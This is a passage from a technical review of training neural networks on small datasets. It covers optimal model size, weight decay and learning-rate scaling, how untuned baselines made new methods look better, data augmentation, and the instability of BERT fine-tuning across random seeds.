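$$p^* = \left(\frac{\alpha\,u\,n^{\delta}}{\gamma\,w}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}.$$

Below the best size, $p^*$, a larger network helps because it can represent more of the rule. Above it, the extra overfitting raises the loss more than the added capacity lowers it. The best size grows with the number of examples. For two-layer networks trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits, the lowest loss came at about 250,000 parameters, in an experiment that tested networks with up to 74 million. Bryant and Liu used no weight decay in those runs. They state that the constants hold only for one way of training, so $p^*$ may not be the best size for the same data if the network is trained differently.

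Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, argued for using small networks to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs of Madagascar. They compared five sizes of YOLO11, a widely used object detector, from 2.6 million to 57 million parameters. They planned 180 runs, training each size on four amounts of data at three image resolutions with three random seeds. By their count, the networks had between 300 and 80,000 parameters per training image. The paper gives the size of the full training set as 8,977 images in one place and 7,180 in another.

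The scores below are mAP50 values averaged over the four amounts of data. mAP50 runs from 0 to 1 and counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

| Image width | 2.6M parameters | 9.5M | 20.1M | 25.4M | 57.0M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 pixels | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.413 |
| 640 pixels | 0.433 | 0.441 | 0.436 | 0.413 | 0.429 |
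| 1,280 pixels | 0.444 | 0.448 | 0.436 | 0.410 | 0.390 |

These differences are much smaller than the title suggests. The second smallest network did best at every resolution, and at 416 pixels the largest scored slightly higher than the smallest. The largest was clearly behind only at 1,280 pixels, where the comparison is least reliable. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi left out some runs that did not fit in memory, and in one passage they say they evaluated all five sizes only at 416 pixels. Their headline result is that the smallest network is 22 times as efficient as the largest, with efficiency defined as the score divided by the size of the model file. Almost all of that ratio comes from file size, because the smallest network's file is 21 times smaller.

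The results support choosing a small detector for this job, since it needs less computation and is about as accurate. They are weaker evidence that size itself reduced accuracy, because every network was trained with the same learning rate, the same light weight decay of 0.0005 and the same 50 epochs. The 25-million-parameter network was also still improving with more data. Going from half the dataset to all of it raised its score by 0.025, compared with 0.007 for the smallest network.

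Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports a larger effect in *Less is More*, which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. This model solves a Sudoku by repeatedly applying one small network to its own draft answer. She trained it on 1,000 difficult puzzles and tested it on 423,000 others. A version with four layers and 10 million parameters solved 79.5% of the test puzzles, while a version with two layers and 5 million parameters solved 87.4%.

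When she removed two layers, she also increased the passes through the inner loop from three to six. This kept the total number of layer applications nearly the same, at 42 for the smaller version and 48 for the larger. The experiment therefore compares fewer parameters, each used more often, with more parameters used less often. Fewer parameters also gave higher accuracy in another of her comparisons. Using two separate networks, one to update the reasoning and one to update the answer, doubled the parameters and lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%.

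Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the smaller network overfits less, but says she has no theory for this. The network's design mattered at least as much as its size. Replacing one component of the Sudoku network with self-attention, the standard mechanism in language models, reduced accuracy to 74.7%. On large mazes, the version with self-attention solved 85.3% of them, while the version without it solved none.

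### Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

The strongest evidence against using small networks comes from language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so researchers have begun to study how best to train models when text is limited and computing power is not.

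In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained on only 200 million tokens. Using common settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, they tried to use extra computation by repeating the text and enlarging the model, but both eventually stopped helping. Too many epochs raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size.

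They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, and 3.2 for the two largest, more than 30 times the usual setting. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following

$$L(p) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{p^{1.02}},$$

with $p$ in billions of parameters. The best loss from common practice was 3.75. In terms of perplexity, which is $e^L$ and roughly measures how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, the improvement from 3.75 to the limit of 3.43 is from 43 to 31. The limit is an extrapolation from four model sizes. Without extrapolating, Kim and colleagues estimate that common practice would need 2.09 times as much text to match their 1.4-billion-parameter model.

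Averaging several models was a better use of the extra computation than training a larger one. Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, then averaged their outputs. Three of these together beat the limit of 3.43 that they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging reduces the variance part of the error because the models' accidental errors tend to cancel. The members of a large ensemble did best with more epochs and less weight decay than a model used alone, since averaging removes some of the overfitting. The estimated limit for an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size was 3.17.

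A small model can also achieve much of this gain. Kim and colleagues generated new text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone and 3.32 for the ensemble. Better parameter values existed but ordinary training did not find them, as with the small image networks of Fan and colleagues.

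Their learning curves run from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Loss fell toward a floor as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent between 0.23 and 0.24 and similar floors for common practice, strong weight decay and ensembles of large models. A hundredfold cut in data would therefore roughly triple the loss above the floor with any of these methods. Better training lowered the whole curve by a constant factor, as if the dataset had grown. Most points on these curves are themselves extrapolated limits, so small differences in slope could easily have gone unnoticed.

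Later work also found that the best settings depend on the ratio of model size to data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes through the text and added an overfitting penalty to the usual power law. In its simplest form, the penalty is $P\,R\,p/n$, where $R$ is the number of passes after the first and $P$ measures how much repetition harms a given way of training. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%. With only a single pass, the stronger weight decay increased the loss, so its benefit comes from limiting the harm of repetition.

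Lovelace and colleagues also found that larger models trained for fewer epochs could beat smaller ones trained for longer. With 250 million tokens, the same amount of computation, and the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, a model with 700 million parameters reached a perplexity of 22.9 after 5 epochs, while one with 280 million parameters reached 25.3 after 12.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, measured how weight decay should change with the model and the data. Their best values were proportional to

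$$p^{0.40}\,R_{\text{ep}}^{0.66}\,n^{-0.87},$$

where $R_{\text{ep}}$ is the number of epochs. Ten times as many parameters call for about 2.5 times the weight decay, and a tenth of the data calls for about 7.4 times. With fixed settings and 100 million tokens, the loss bottomed out at 3.35 and then rose as they spent more computation. With adjusted settings and ensembles, it was 3.27 at the same budget and under 3.20 at ten times that budget. As the budget grew, the best model size and number of epochs levelled off, and nearly all further computation went into training more ensemble members.

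Other forms of regularisation help too. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token from text with some tokens hidden at random. They estimate that this helps about as much as training on 1.3 times the amount of unique text.

### What could reconcile the results

Differences in regularisation explain much of the disagreement. With the usual weight decay, Kim and colleagues also found that their largest model did worse than a smaller one. The largest model did better only when they tuned the weight decay for each size. Zhouluo used no regularisation, and Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi used the same light setting throughout. The larger networks in those studies may have done worse because these settings suited them poorly.

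The Sudoku result is harder to explain this way. Jolicoeur-Martineau used a weight decay of 1.0, trained on 1,000 rearranged versions of each puzzle and averaged the parameters over training, which is already strong regularisation. The paper gives one set of training settings for Sudoku, so the four-layer version might have needed different ones. The task may also favour a small network used repeatedly, because solving a Sudoku means applying the same few rules many times. Predicting web text also requires storing many separate facts and phrases, which takes up parameters.

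Pretraining complicates the comparison further. Kim and colleagues trained their main models from random starting values, but the YOLO11 networks had already learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi argue that this earlier training was of no use, because the networks found almost no solar panels before further training. But COCO does not label solar panels, so this result is weak evidence about whether the networks had learned edges and textures that would help later. Training the same detectors from random values would have shown whether the earlier training helped. Stronger weight decay might not have helped the larger detectors anyway. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing language model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, weight decay did not help, though ensembles still did.

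The amounts of data are also hard to compare. Kim and colleagues' largest model had 7 parameters per token, while the detectors had at least 300 per image and the Wide ResNet had about 22,000 per image in its 500-image test. These ratios are not equivalent, because every token in a text is a prediction target, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has only one label. There is no agreed way to convert one ratio into the other, so the language results may not carry over to a few hundred images.

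Even the language studies do not fully agree about single models. Kim and colleagues searched for the best settings at each model size and found that the loss kept falling as size increased, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Baron and colleagues chose the settings with a formula, and without ensembles their loss eventually rose again at the largest budgets. They suggest that they may have extrapolated the formula too far beyond the runs used to fit it. Weight decay may also only delay the point at which a larger model increases the loss.

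None of the image or puzzle studies that favoured small networks trained several sizes of one network from random starting values on a few hundred labelled images, with weight decay and training length tuned separately for each size. Someone with 500 images therefore has good reason to try a small network, but not to rule out a larger one before tuning its regularisation.

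## Why training settings from large datasets fail on small ones

People often copy the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs from published work that used tens of thousands of images or more. The effect of each setting depends on the size of the dataset, so the same values train a network differently, and usually worse, on 500 images.

### Fewer steps in every epoch

The number of times that gradient descent updates the network is

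$$\text{steps} = \text{epochs} \times \frac{n}{b},$$

for $n$ training images and batches of $b$. With the 200 epochs and batches of 128 that Zagoruyko and Komodakis used, 50,000 images give 78,000 steps (390 per epoch), but 500 images give only about 800 (4 per epoch). The network gets 1% of the updates, and its poor accuracy may look like the price of scarce data when it is partly undertrained.

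Smaller batches and more epochs restore the number of training steps. Splitting 500 images into batches of 10 gives 50 steps per epoch, so 1,500 epochs give 75,000 steps. *No Data Augmentation?* (Brigato and Mougiakakou, 2023) compared this schedule with one of 25,000 steps on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The longer schedule raised the best test accuracy by 4 points for the narrowest of four Wide ResNets and by 1.5 to 2.1 points for the others. Tripling the length again did not significantly improve the narrowest network's accuracy.

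### Learning rate, batch size and noise

Some of the noise in batch gradients is useful, because it pushes training away from sharp minima. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Smith and Le derived a measure of its strength,

$$g \approx \frac{\eta\, n}{b},$$

where $n$ appears because they measure the noise against the loss summed over all examples. If the best $g$ stays the same, the best batch size is proportional to $\eta n$. Cutting the data from 50,000 images to 500 at a fixed learning rate would then call for batches of about 1 instead of 128.

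That number is too extreme to use. In Smith and Le's experiments, the best batch size grew in proportion to the dataset only above about 20,000 images. With 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a learning rate of 1.0, their network could not train on batches smaller than about 10. Batches of 30 still gave better test accuracy than using all 1,000 images at every step, so the advice to use small batches applies even where the formula fails.

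The learning rate needs little adjustment for the length of training. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that when the number of epochs for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose 128-fold, the learning rate with the best test accuracy only halved, while the one with the lowest training loss fell 16-fold. Someone who picks the learning rate by training loss in a long run will therefore tend to set it too low for the best test accuracy.

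### Why weight decay has to rise

At each step, weight decay multiplies every parameter by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay setting. After $t$ steps, an old update has shrunk to about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of its original size, so the parameters mostly reflect the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Measured in epochs, this memory lasts

$$\tau = \frac{b}{\eta\,\lambda\,n}.$$

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, derived this for AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They found that the best $\tau$ stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew, so with a fixed learning rate and batch size, the best weight decay is proportional to $1/n$. Their image experiments used 80,000 to 1.28 million images, so applying the rule to a few hundred images is an extrapolation.

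A search described below allows a rough check. Common defaults for large image datasets are a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the settings selected in the search included batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.0046. This gives 7.8 times fewer steps per epoch than training on 50,000 images in batches of 128, and the learning rate is 22 times smaller. Keeping $\tau$ constant would therefore require about 170 times the default weight decay, or 0.017. The selected value was 0.0053, about a third of the prediction but 53 times the default. Close agreement would have been surprising because the network was not trained with AdamW.

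Weight decay also affects how much each gradient step changes a modern image network. These networks rescale the signals between layers, so doubling a layer's weights hardly changes the output but reduces the effect of each step. Weight decay keeps the weights small enough for the steps to remain effective. Brigato and Mougiakakou trained WRN-16-10, a slightly wider version of WRN-16-8, on 500 images with a learning rate of 0.18. Its test accuracy was 54.1% with a weight decay of 0.00014, 61.0% with 0.003 and 65.2% with 0.0083. At 0.023, less than three times the best setting, accuracy fell to 33.2%, and at anything higher the network did no better than guessing.

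### Tuned networks on six small datasets

*Tune It or Don't Use It*, a 2021 benchmark by Brigato and colleagues, tested how much these settings matter across different kinds of images. It compared an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy loss to eight methods designed for small datasets. The ordinary network was WRN-16-8 for ciFAIR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 with the duplicated test images replaced, and ResNet-50 for the other datasets.

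For every method and dataset, Brigato and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, weight decays from 0.00001 to 0.1 and three batch sizes, along with any settings specific to the method. They stopped unpromising runs early. They then trained the chosen configuration ten times and averaged the test scores. The accuracies below, in percent, give every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Configurations tried | Tuned ordinary network | Harmonic Networks |
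|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (sample) | 1,000 kinds of object | 50,000 | 100 | 44.97 | 46.36 |
| ciFAIR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 500 | 250 | 58.22 | 56.50 |
| CUB | 200 bird species | 5,994 | 100 | 71.44 | 72.26 |
| EuroSAT | 10 land types, from satellites | 500 | 250 | 90.27 | 92.09 |
| ISIC 2018 | 7 skin conditions | 560 | 100 | 67.19 | 70.42 |
| CLaMM | 12 medieval scripts | 600 | 100 | 75.34 | 74.59 |
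| Average | | | | 67.90 | 68.70 |

Only Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from the fixed wave patterns used in image compression, had a higher average accuracy than the ordinary network. The next best method averaged 64.92%. On ciFAIR-10, the accuracies of 46% with default settings and 58% with tuned ones come from a grid of settings scored on the test images. This slightly favours the best combination, but the search on validation images also led to 58.22%.

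The chosen learning rates ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0074, far below the default of 0.1. The weight decays ranged from 0.0004 to 0.018. Configurations with a higher learning rate tended to have a lower weight decay, as expected if the product of the two matters. The correlation between their logarithms was −0.58 across all methods.

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with ten specialised methods in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*. They dropped ImageNet and, for every dataset except CUB, drew three different training samples and searched for settings separately on each. They also ran the ordinary network with the default learning rate and weight decay on every dataset. The table shows the settings from one of the three searches.

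| Dataset | Default accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Batch size | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 | 46.52 | 55.18 | 10 | 0.0046 | 0.0053 |
| CUB | 53.24 | 70.79 | 8 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 |
| ISIC 2018 | 57.33 | 64.49 | 8 | 0.0007 | 0.0416 |
| EuroSAT | 83.48 | 90.58 | 25 | 0.0048 | 0.0631 |
| CLaMM | 48.12 | 70.15 | 8 | 0.0018 | 0.0181 |
| Average | 57.74 | 70.24 | | | |

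Tuning raised accuracy by 12.5 points on average. The gain on ciFAIR-10 was 8.7 points, down from 12 in 2021, so the single sample used then had been a favourable one. The weight decays for ISIC 2018 and EuroSAT should be read with some caution, because the paper's text gives 0.018 as the highest value found. Harmonic Networks now led clearly, with an average of 74.00%, and none of the other nine methods beat the tuned ordinary network overall. Accuracy also rose when Brigato and colleagues trained the tuned networks further on images of twice the width and height, from 71.4% to 80.6% on the birds and from 75.3% to 81.5% on the manuscripts.

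Brigato and Mougiakakou have since further improved ordinary training on 500 CIFAR-10 images, starting from a Wide ResNet with 170,000 parameters that scored 53.3%. Choosing the settings differently, as described below, raised this to 56.9%, and removing momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raised it to 58.1%. A network three times as wide as the original reached 62.8%, and one ten times as wide reached 65.2%. With 75,000 steps instead of 25,000, the score rose to 65.9%, and a network 22 times as wide as the original, with 83 million parameters, reached 66.5%.

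A larger network can outperform a smaller one even with 50 images per class, if its learning rate and weight decay suit the data. This evidence comes from one dataset, and the comparisons of width and training length used the test images. Doing so could have raised the final score a little, but is very unlikely to account for the 7 points gained by making the network ten times wider.

### How weak baselines made new methods look better

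A paper that introduces a method usually compares it with an ordinary network, the baseline. If the authors tune the new method but leave the baseline at its default settings, the method appears to help even when it does not. The table compares published accuracies with those from the two benchmarks, using the 2021 results for the first three rows and the 2022 results for the others.

| Method and dataset | Published: method | Published: baseline | Retuned: method | Retuned: baseline |
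|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks, CIFAR-10 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Harmonic Networks, CIFAR-10 | 58.4 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| Full Convolution, ImageNet | 31–32 | 26.39 | 36.6 | 44.97 |
| Cosine loss, CUB | 67.6 | 51.9 | 66.9 | 70.8 |
| Auxiliary Learning, CUB | 44.5 | 37.2 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

Every method led its published baseline by 5 points or more, but fell behind once both the method and the baseline were tuned. The methods mostly matched their own published scores, so the error was in the comparison with the baselines. Someone who trained Deep Hybrid Networks on 500 images could have reached about the published 54.7%, but an ordinary network with a higher weight decay would have done better.

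The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable because the original papers used their own random training samples and training procedures. Those that used CIFAR-10 also tested on the original images, which are slightly easier because of the duplicates. The test set therefore cannot explain the retuned baseline's higher score, but the choice of training sample can explain part of it. Averaged over the three samples of 2022, the retuned baseline scored 55.2% and Harmonic Networks scored 58.0%, an advantage about half as large as the published one. The default settings gave 46.52% on those samples, almost exactly the 46.5% published with Deep Hybrid Networks.

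Tuning only some of the settings can also make a comparison misleading. The researchers who proposed the cosine loss, which considers only the direction of the network's outputs and not their size, tuned the learning rate for both losses but fixed the weight decay at a small value. Brigato and colleagues tried eight values of weight decay on ciFAIR-10, and the cosine loss did better at six of them. The ordinary loss did better only when they tuned both the learning rate and the weight decay.

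### What data augmentation adds

Data augmentation randomly changes each training image every time the network trains on it, but keeps the label. For example, an image of a dog shifted by three pixels is still labeled "dog". Many functions that fit the original images would mislabel the shifted copies, so training on those copies makes the network less likely to learn one of these functions.

Which changes to a training image are safe depends on what the label means. Mirroring is harmless for most photographs of objects, but it can turn a digit or a letter into something else. The two benchmarks used both horizontal and vertical flips for skin lesions and satellite images, which have no natural top or bottom, and no flips for medieval handwriting. Random crops also have to leave enough of the object visible. The benchmarks kept at least 40% of the image area for birds and skin lesions, and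 at least 20% for manuscripts.

Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, measured how much augmentation improves accuracy at different dataset sizes. They shifted images from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). They also mirrored the CIFAR-10 images and varied the brightness and contrast of the SVHN images. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-20, a small residual network, without and with augmentation.

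| Images per class | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.3 → 26.6 | 20.3 → 31.4 | 62.3 → 70.9 |
| 40 | 31.9 → 38.5 | 54.7 → 74.6 | 77.0 → 79.5 |
| 160 | 44.7 → 60.3 | 83.5 → 87.9 | 84.1 → 86.2 |
| 320 | 51.3 → 71.0 | 86.7 → 90.5 | 86.9 → 89.0 |
| 1,280 | 71.5 → 84.8 | 92.2 → 93.8 | 90.5 → 91.9 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 was smallest with the fewest images, ten per class, because shifting so few examples helps little. On house numbers, which vary less in shape, the gain peaked at about 20 points with 40 images per class. A simpler convolutional network gained less, at most 8 points on CIFAR-10.

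These gains are rough estimates because Brigato and Iocchi did not tune the learning rate or weight decay for each case, and they reported the highest test accuracy reached during training. They also trained longer with augmentation for most dataset sizes, which would help by itself. They found that dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, also helped. Dropping 70% of the units in the last layer raised the simpler network's accuracy on house numbers from 55.5% to 64.7% with 40 images per class.

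Augmentation seems to need less retuning than weight decay or dropout. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) compares networks trained with augmentation alone to networks that also used the usual weight decay and dropout. On full datasets, augmentation alone improved accuracy by a relative 8.6% on average, compared with 7.9% for all three together, and its advantage was larger on smaller datasets. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) suggests that the weight decay and dropout values, which were tuned on the full datasets, were no longer suitable when networks were trained on 10% of the data. Both comparisons removed weight decay and dropout together and retuned neither, so they are not evidence against the tuned weight decay in the benchmarks.

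Stronger augmentation can replace some of this tuning and widening. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels. In a comparison by Brigato and Mougiakakou, it brought WRN-16-8 to 66.2% accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, about the same as their far larger network reached with only shifts and flips.

### Too few images to tune on

A user with 500 images has few to spare for tuning the training settings. If 200 of the images form the validation set and accuracy is near 50%, a validation score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200}$, or 3.5 percentage points, and the accuracies of good configurations often differ by less than that.

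A small validation set can lead to a poor choice of settings. Brigato and Mougiakakou tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on the smallest Wide ResNet. The combination that did best on the 200 validation images scored 52.5% there and 53.3% on the test set. Another, with the same learning rate and about a third of the weight decay, scored 59.8% on the test set but only 45.0% on the validation images, where it got 15 fewer correct answers than the first combination. Some of the 6.5-point difference in test accuracy is luck, since 59.8% was the highest of 100 test scores. The search also trained on only 300 images, and the best settings for 500 may differ.

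The same problem occurred with the cosine loss in the 2022 benchmark, where the search result was about 5 points below the best result from a grid search scored on the test images. Brigato and colleagues averaged over three searches to reduce the effect of such accidents on their comparison, but a user who runs only one search can't average out a poor result.

One alternative is to choose the settings without a validation set. Brigato and Mougiakakou kept only the configurations that fitted every training image and chose the one whose parameters had the smallest norm after the first epoch. This raised the smallest network's accuracy from 53.3% to 56.9%.

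*Twin* (Brigato and Mougiakakou, 2024) develops the idea into a general rule. If any configurations reach 99% training accuracy, the rule selects the one among them with the smallest final parameter norm. Otherwise, it selects the one with the lowest training loss. The rule uses the norm because a network that already fits all its examples can keep lowering the training loss by enlarging its parameters, without improving its predictions on new images. The derivation assumes a particular curve relating training loss to test loss, so the main evidence for the rule is its results. The table gives average accuracies on CUB, ISIC 2018, EuroSAT and CLaMM.

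| Network | Chosen on validation images | Chosen by the rule | Chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million parameters) | 69.2 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 74.0 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 (89 million) | 73.7 | 75.6 | 75.9 |

The rule came close to the best available choice for the two larger networks but not for the smallest. Its lead for ResNet-50 is uncertain because the validation figures come from the 2022 benchmark, which used different training runs. On EuroSAT, the validation figures are higher than those for choosing on the test set, which could not happen if both had selected from the same networks.

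On eleven medical image datasets, most of them much larger, the rule averaged 83.1% and validation averaged 83.2%, so validation works when the validation set is large enough. The rule covers only the learning rate and weight decay. Someone with 500 images must still choose the batch size, training length and augmentation by judgement or from a few noisy validation scores.

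## What pretraining changes when the new dataset is small

The networks in Brigato and colleagues' benchmarks started from random parameters, so they had to learn everything, including what an edge looks like, from a few hundred images. Most people with so little data start from a network pretrained on a much larger dataset. Pretraining can greatly reduce the real loss, but it adds new ways for training to fail and for a reported score to be too high.

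### How fine-tuning works

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a typical example. In pretraining, it learned to predict hidden words in a large collection of text. The hidden words served as the answers, so nobody had to label the text. To predict them well, the network had to compute features, internal numbers that reflect the grammar and meaning of a sentence. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, someone who wants to sort sentences into two classes replaces the word-prediction layer with a new, randomly initialized last layer and continues gradient descent on their own labelled examples.

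The two-parameter model from earlier shows why the starting point matters. The true rule was $(2, 0)$, but the single training example fixed only the sum of the parameters, and gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ ended at $(1, 1)$. Suppose pretraining on a related task had left the parameters at $(1.8, 0.1)$. Gradient descent would then raise both equally and end at $(1.85, 0.15)$, close to the true rule. The example corrected the sum of the parameters, while their difference came from pretraining. If pretraining on an unsuitable task had left them at $(-1, 2)$, gradient descent would end at $(-0.5, 2.5)$, which is farther from the true rule than $(1, 1)$.

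### How many parameters to adjust

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, of which only the 2,048 in the last layer were new. Training only the last layer takes little compute and cannot damage the pretrained features, but it works only if those features already separate the classes.

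Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise. They leave a pretrained $d \times k$ matrix $W$ fixed and add a correction to it:

$$W + BA, \qquad B \text{ of size } d \times r, \quad A \text{ of size } r \times k.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so each $d \times k$ matrix has $r(d+k)$ adjustable numbers instead of $dk$. With a rank $r$ of 8, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix in BERT has 16,384 instead of about a million. The table assumes adapters on two such matrices in each of BERT's 24 layers.

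| Method | Parameters adjusted | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 340 million | 100% |
| Adapters of rank 8, plus the last layer | about 788,000 | 0.23% |
| Last layer only | 2,048 | 0.0006% |

A tiny fraction of a large model can still contain many parameters. The adapters in *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) make up 0.16% of a 14-billion-parameter language model, which is over 20 million parameters, about twice as many as in WRN-16-8.

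Training fewer parameters does not reliably help or hurt accuracy on small datasets. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's open Gemma-2 language models on 23 reasoning tasks. With 30 examples per task, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 59.1% with adapters, which train far fewer parameters. With about 150 examples, the two methods were about level, at 70.2% and 69.7%. But *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports a large loss from adapters in a 60-million-parameter model that turns questions into database queries. The model got 70.3% of the queries exactly right after full fine-tuning, 58.9% with adapters of rank 32, and 31.3% with adapters of rank 2, which train fewer parameters still.

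The learning rate can account for some of these differences. In one comparison in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), adapters scored 2.75 points below full fine-tuning over 15 runs when both used learning rates fixed in advance. With selected learning rates, every adapter run came within one point of full fine-tuning's median.

### When the pretraining data does not match

A few hundred examples rarely make up for something that pretraining left out. Bornschein and colleagues gave Gemma-2 up to 1,000 sentence pairs for translating English into Kurdish and Bemba. Fine-tuning on these pairs and putting others in the prompt worked only marginally better than prompting alone, and more pairs hardly helped. Fine-tuning made translations into English slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the models relied mainly on translation skills from pretraining, and that fine-tuning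 made their English somewhat less polished.

A mismatch can be hard to recognise. As with the solar-panel detectors, poor results before fine-tuning do not show whether the pretrained features are useful. The only way to find out is to compare fine-tuning with training from random parameters.

### Fine-tuning runs that fail

Fine-tuning can also go wrong by chance. The random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, determines the starting values of the new last layer and the order of the training examples. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only these two things. On the three tasks with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, the standard deviation of the scores across runs was 6 to 10 points. On the fourth task, with 67,000 examples, it was 0.3 points. The starting values and the order affected the scores about equally. Some runs on the small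 tasks scored about the same as a model that always gives the most common answer.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) traced most of the instability in fine-tuning to the training procedure rather than to the small datasets, which many researchers had blamed. In the failed runs, the loss stayed at the level of random guessing even on the training examples, so the networks were not overfitting. The gradients had almost vanished in the lower layers, which therefore hardly changed.

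Mosbach and colleagues then cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. When they trained for the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than with the full data. Three epochs in batches of 16 is about 190 steps, compared with about 19,600 on the full version of the largest dataset. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, only one run failed across all three datasets, so the instability had come from training for too few steps. Average performance was still lower than with the full data because the models had fewer examples to learn from.

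Their remedy was to train for 20 epochs and restore a correction that the usual recipe left out of Adam, the variant of gradient descent that BERT uses. The correction multiplies the learning rate at step $t$ by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^{t}}}{1-0.9^{t}},$$

which is 0.32 at the first step and 0.15 at the tenth. Without it, the early steps are three to six times too large, just when the new last layer is still random. The table gives the mean over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The scores are accuracy for RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, F1 for MRPC (paraphrases) and a correlation times 100 for CoLA (grammar).

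| Task | Training examples | Usual recipe | Longer, corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,491 | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 3,669 | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On RTE, always giving the more common answer scores 53%, so the average run with the usual recipe had learned nothing useful. A user who trained once and got 51% could easily have concluded that BERT was unsuited to the task.

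Later studies still find failures. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. The standard deviation across seeds was 18.2 points on one version of RTE and 0.07 on a large question-matching dataset. Across all 13 tasks, though, it correlated only weakly with the number of training examples (−0.25). In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) found an average standard deviation of 11.1 points for the same model on six tasks. They argue that the gradients of correctly and wrongly classified examples cancel out. Shrinking the gradients of the correctly classified examples cut the standard deviation to 1.4 points and raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8%.

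Newer models seem steadier on the whole. ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, varied by less than 4 points on nearly every benchmark in *Avey-B* (2026), but by 17.8 on one. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks for adapters on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small current language model. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports only 0.1 to 0.2 points for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. It also found, with another model, that repeating a single seed gave as much variation as changing the seed. Pretrained chest X-ray models were fairly stable too in *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), with a standard deviation of at most 0.014 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

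Most of these newer figures come from three seeds, too few to reliably reveal an occasional collapse. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds. They had 59,107 training examples, so a large model and plenty of data do not rule out a bad run.

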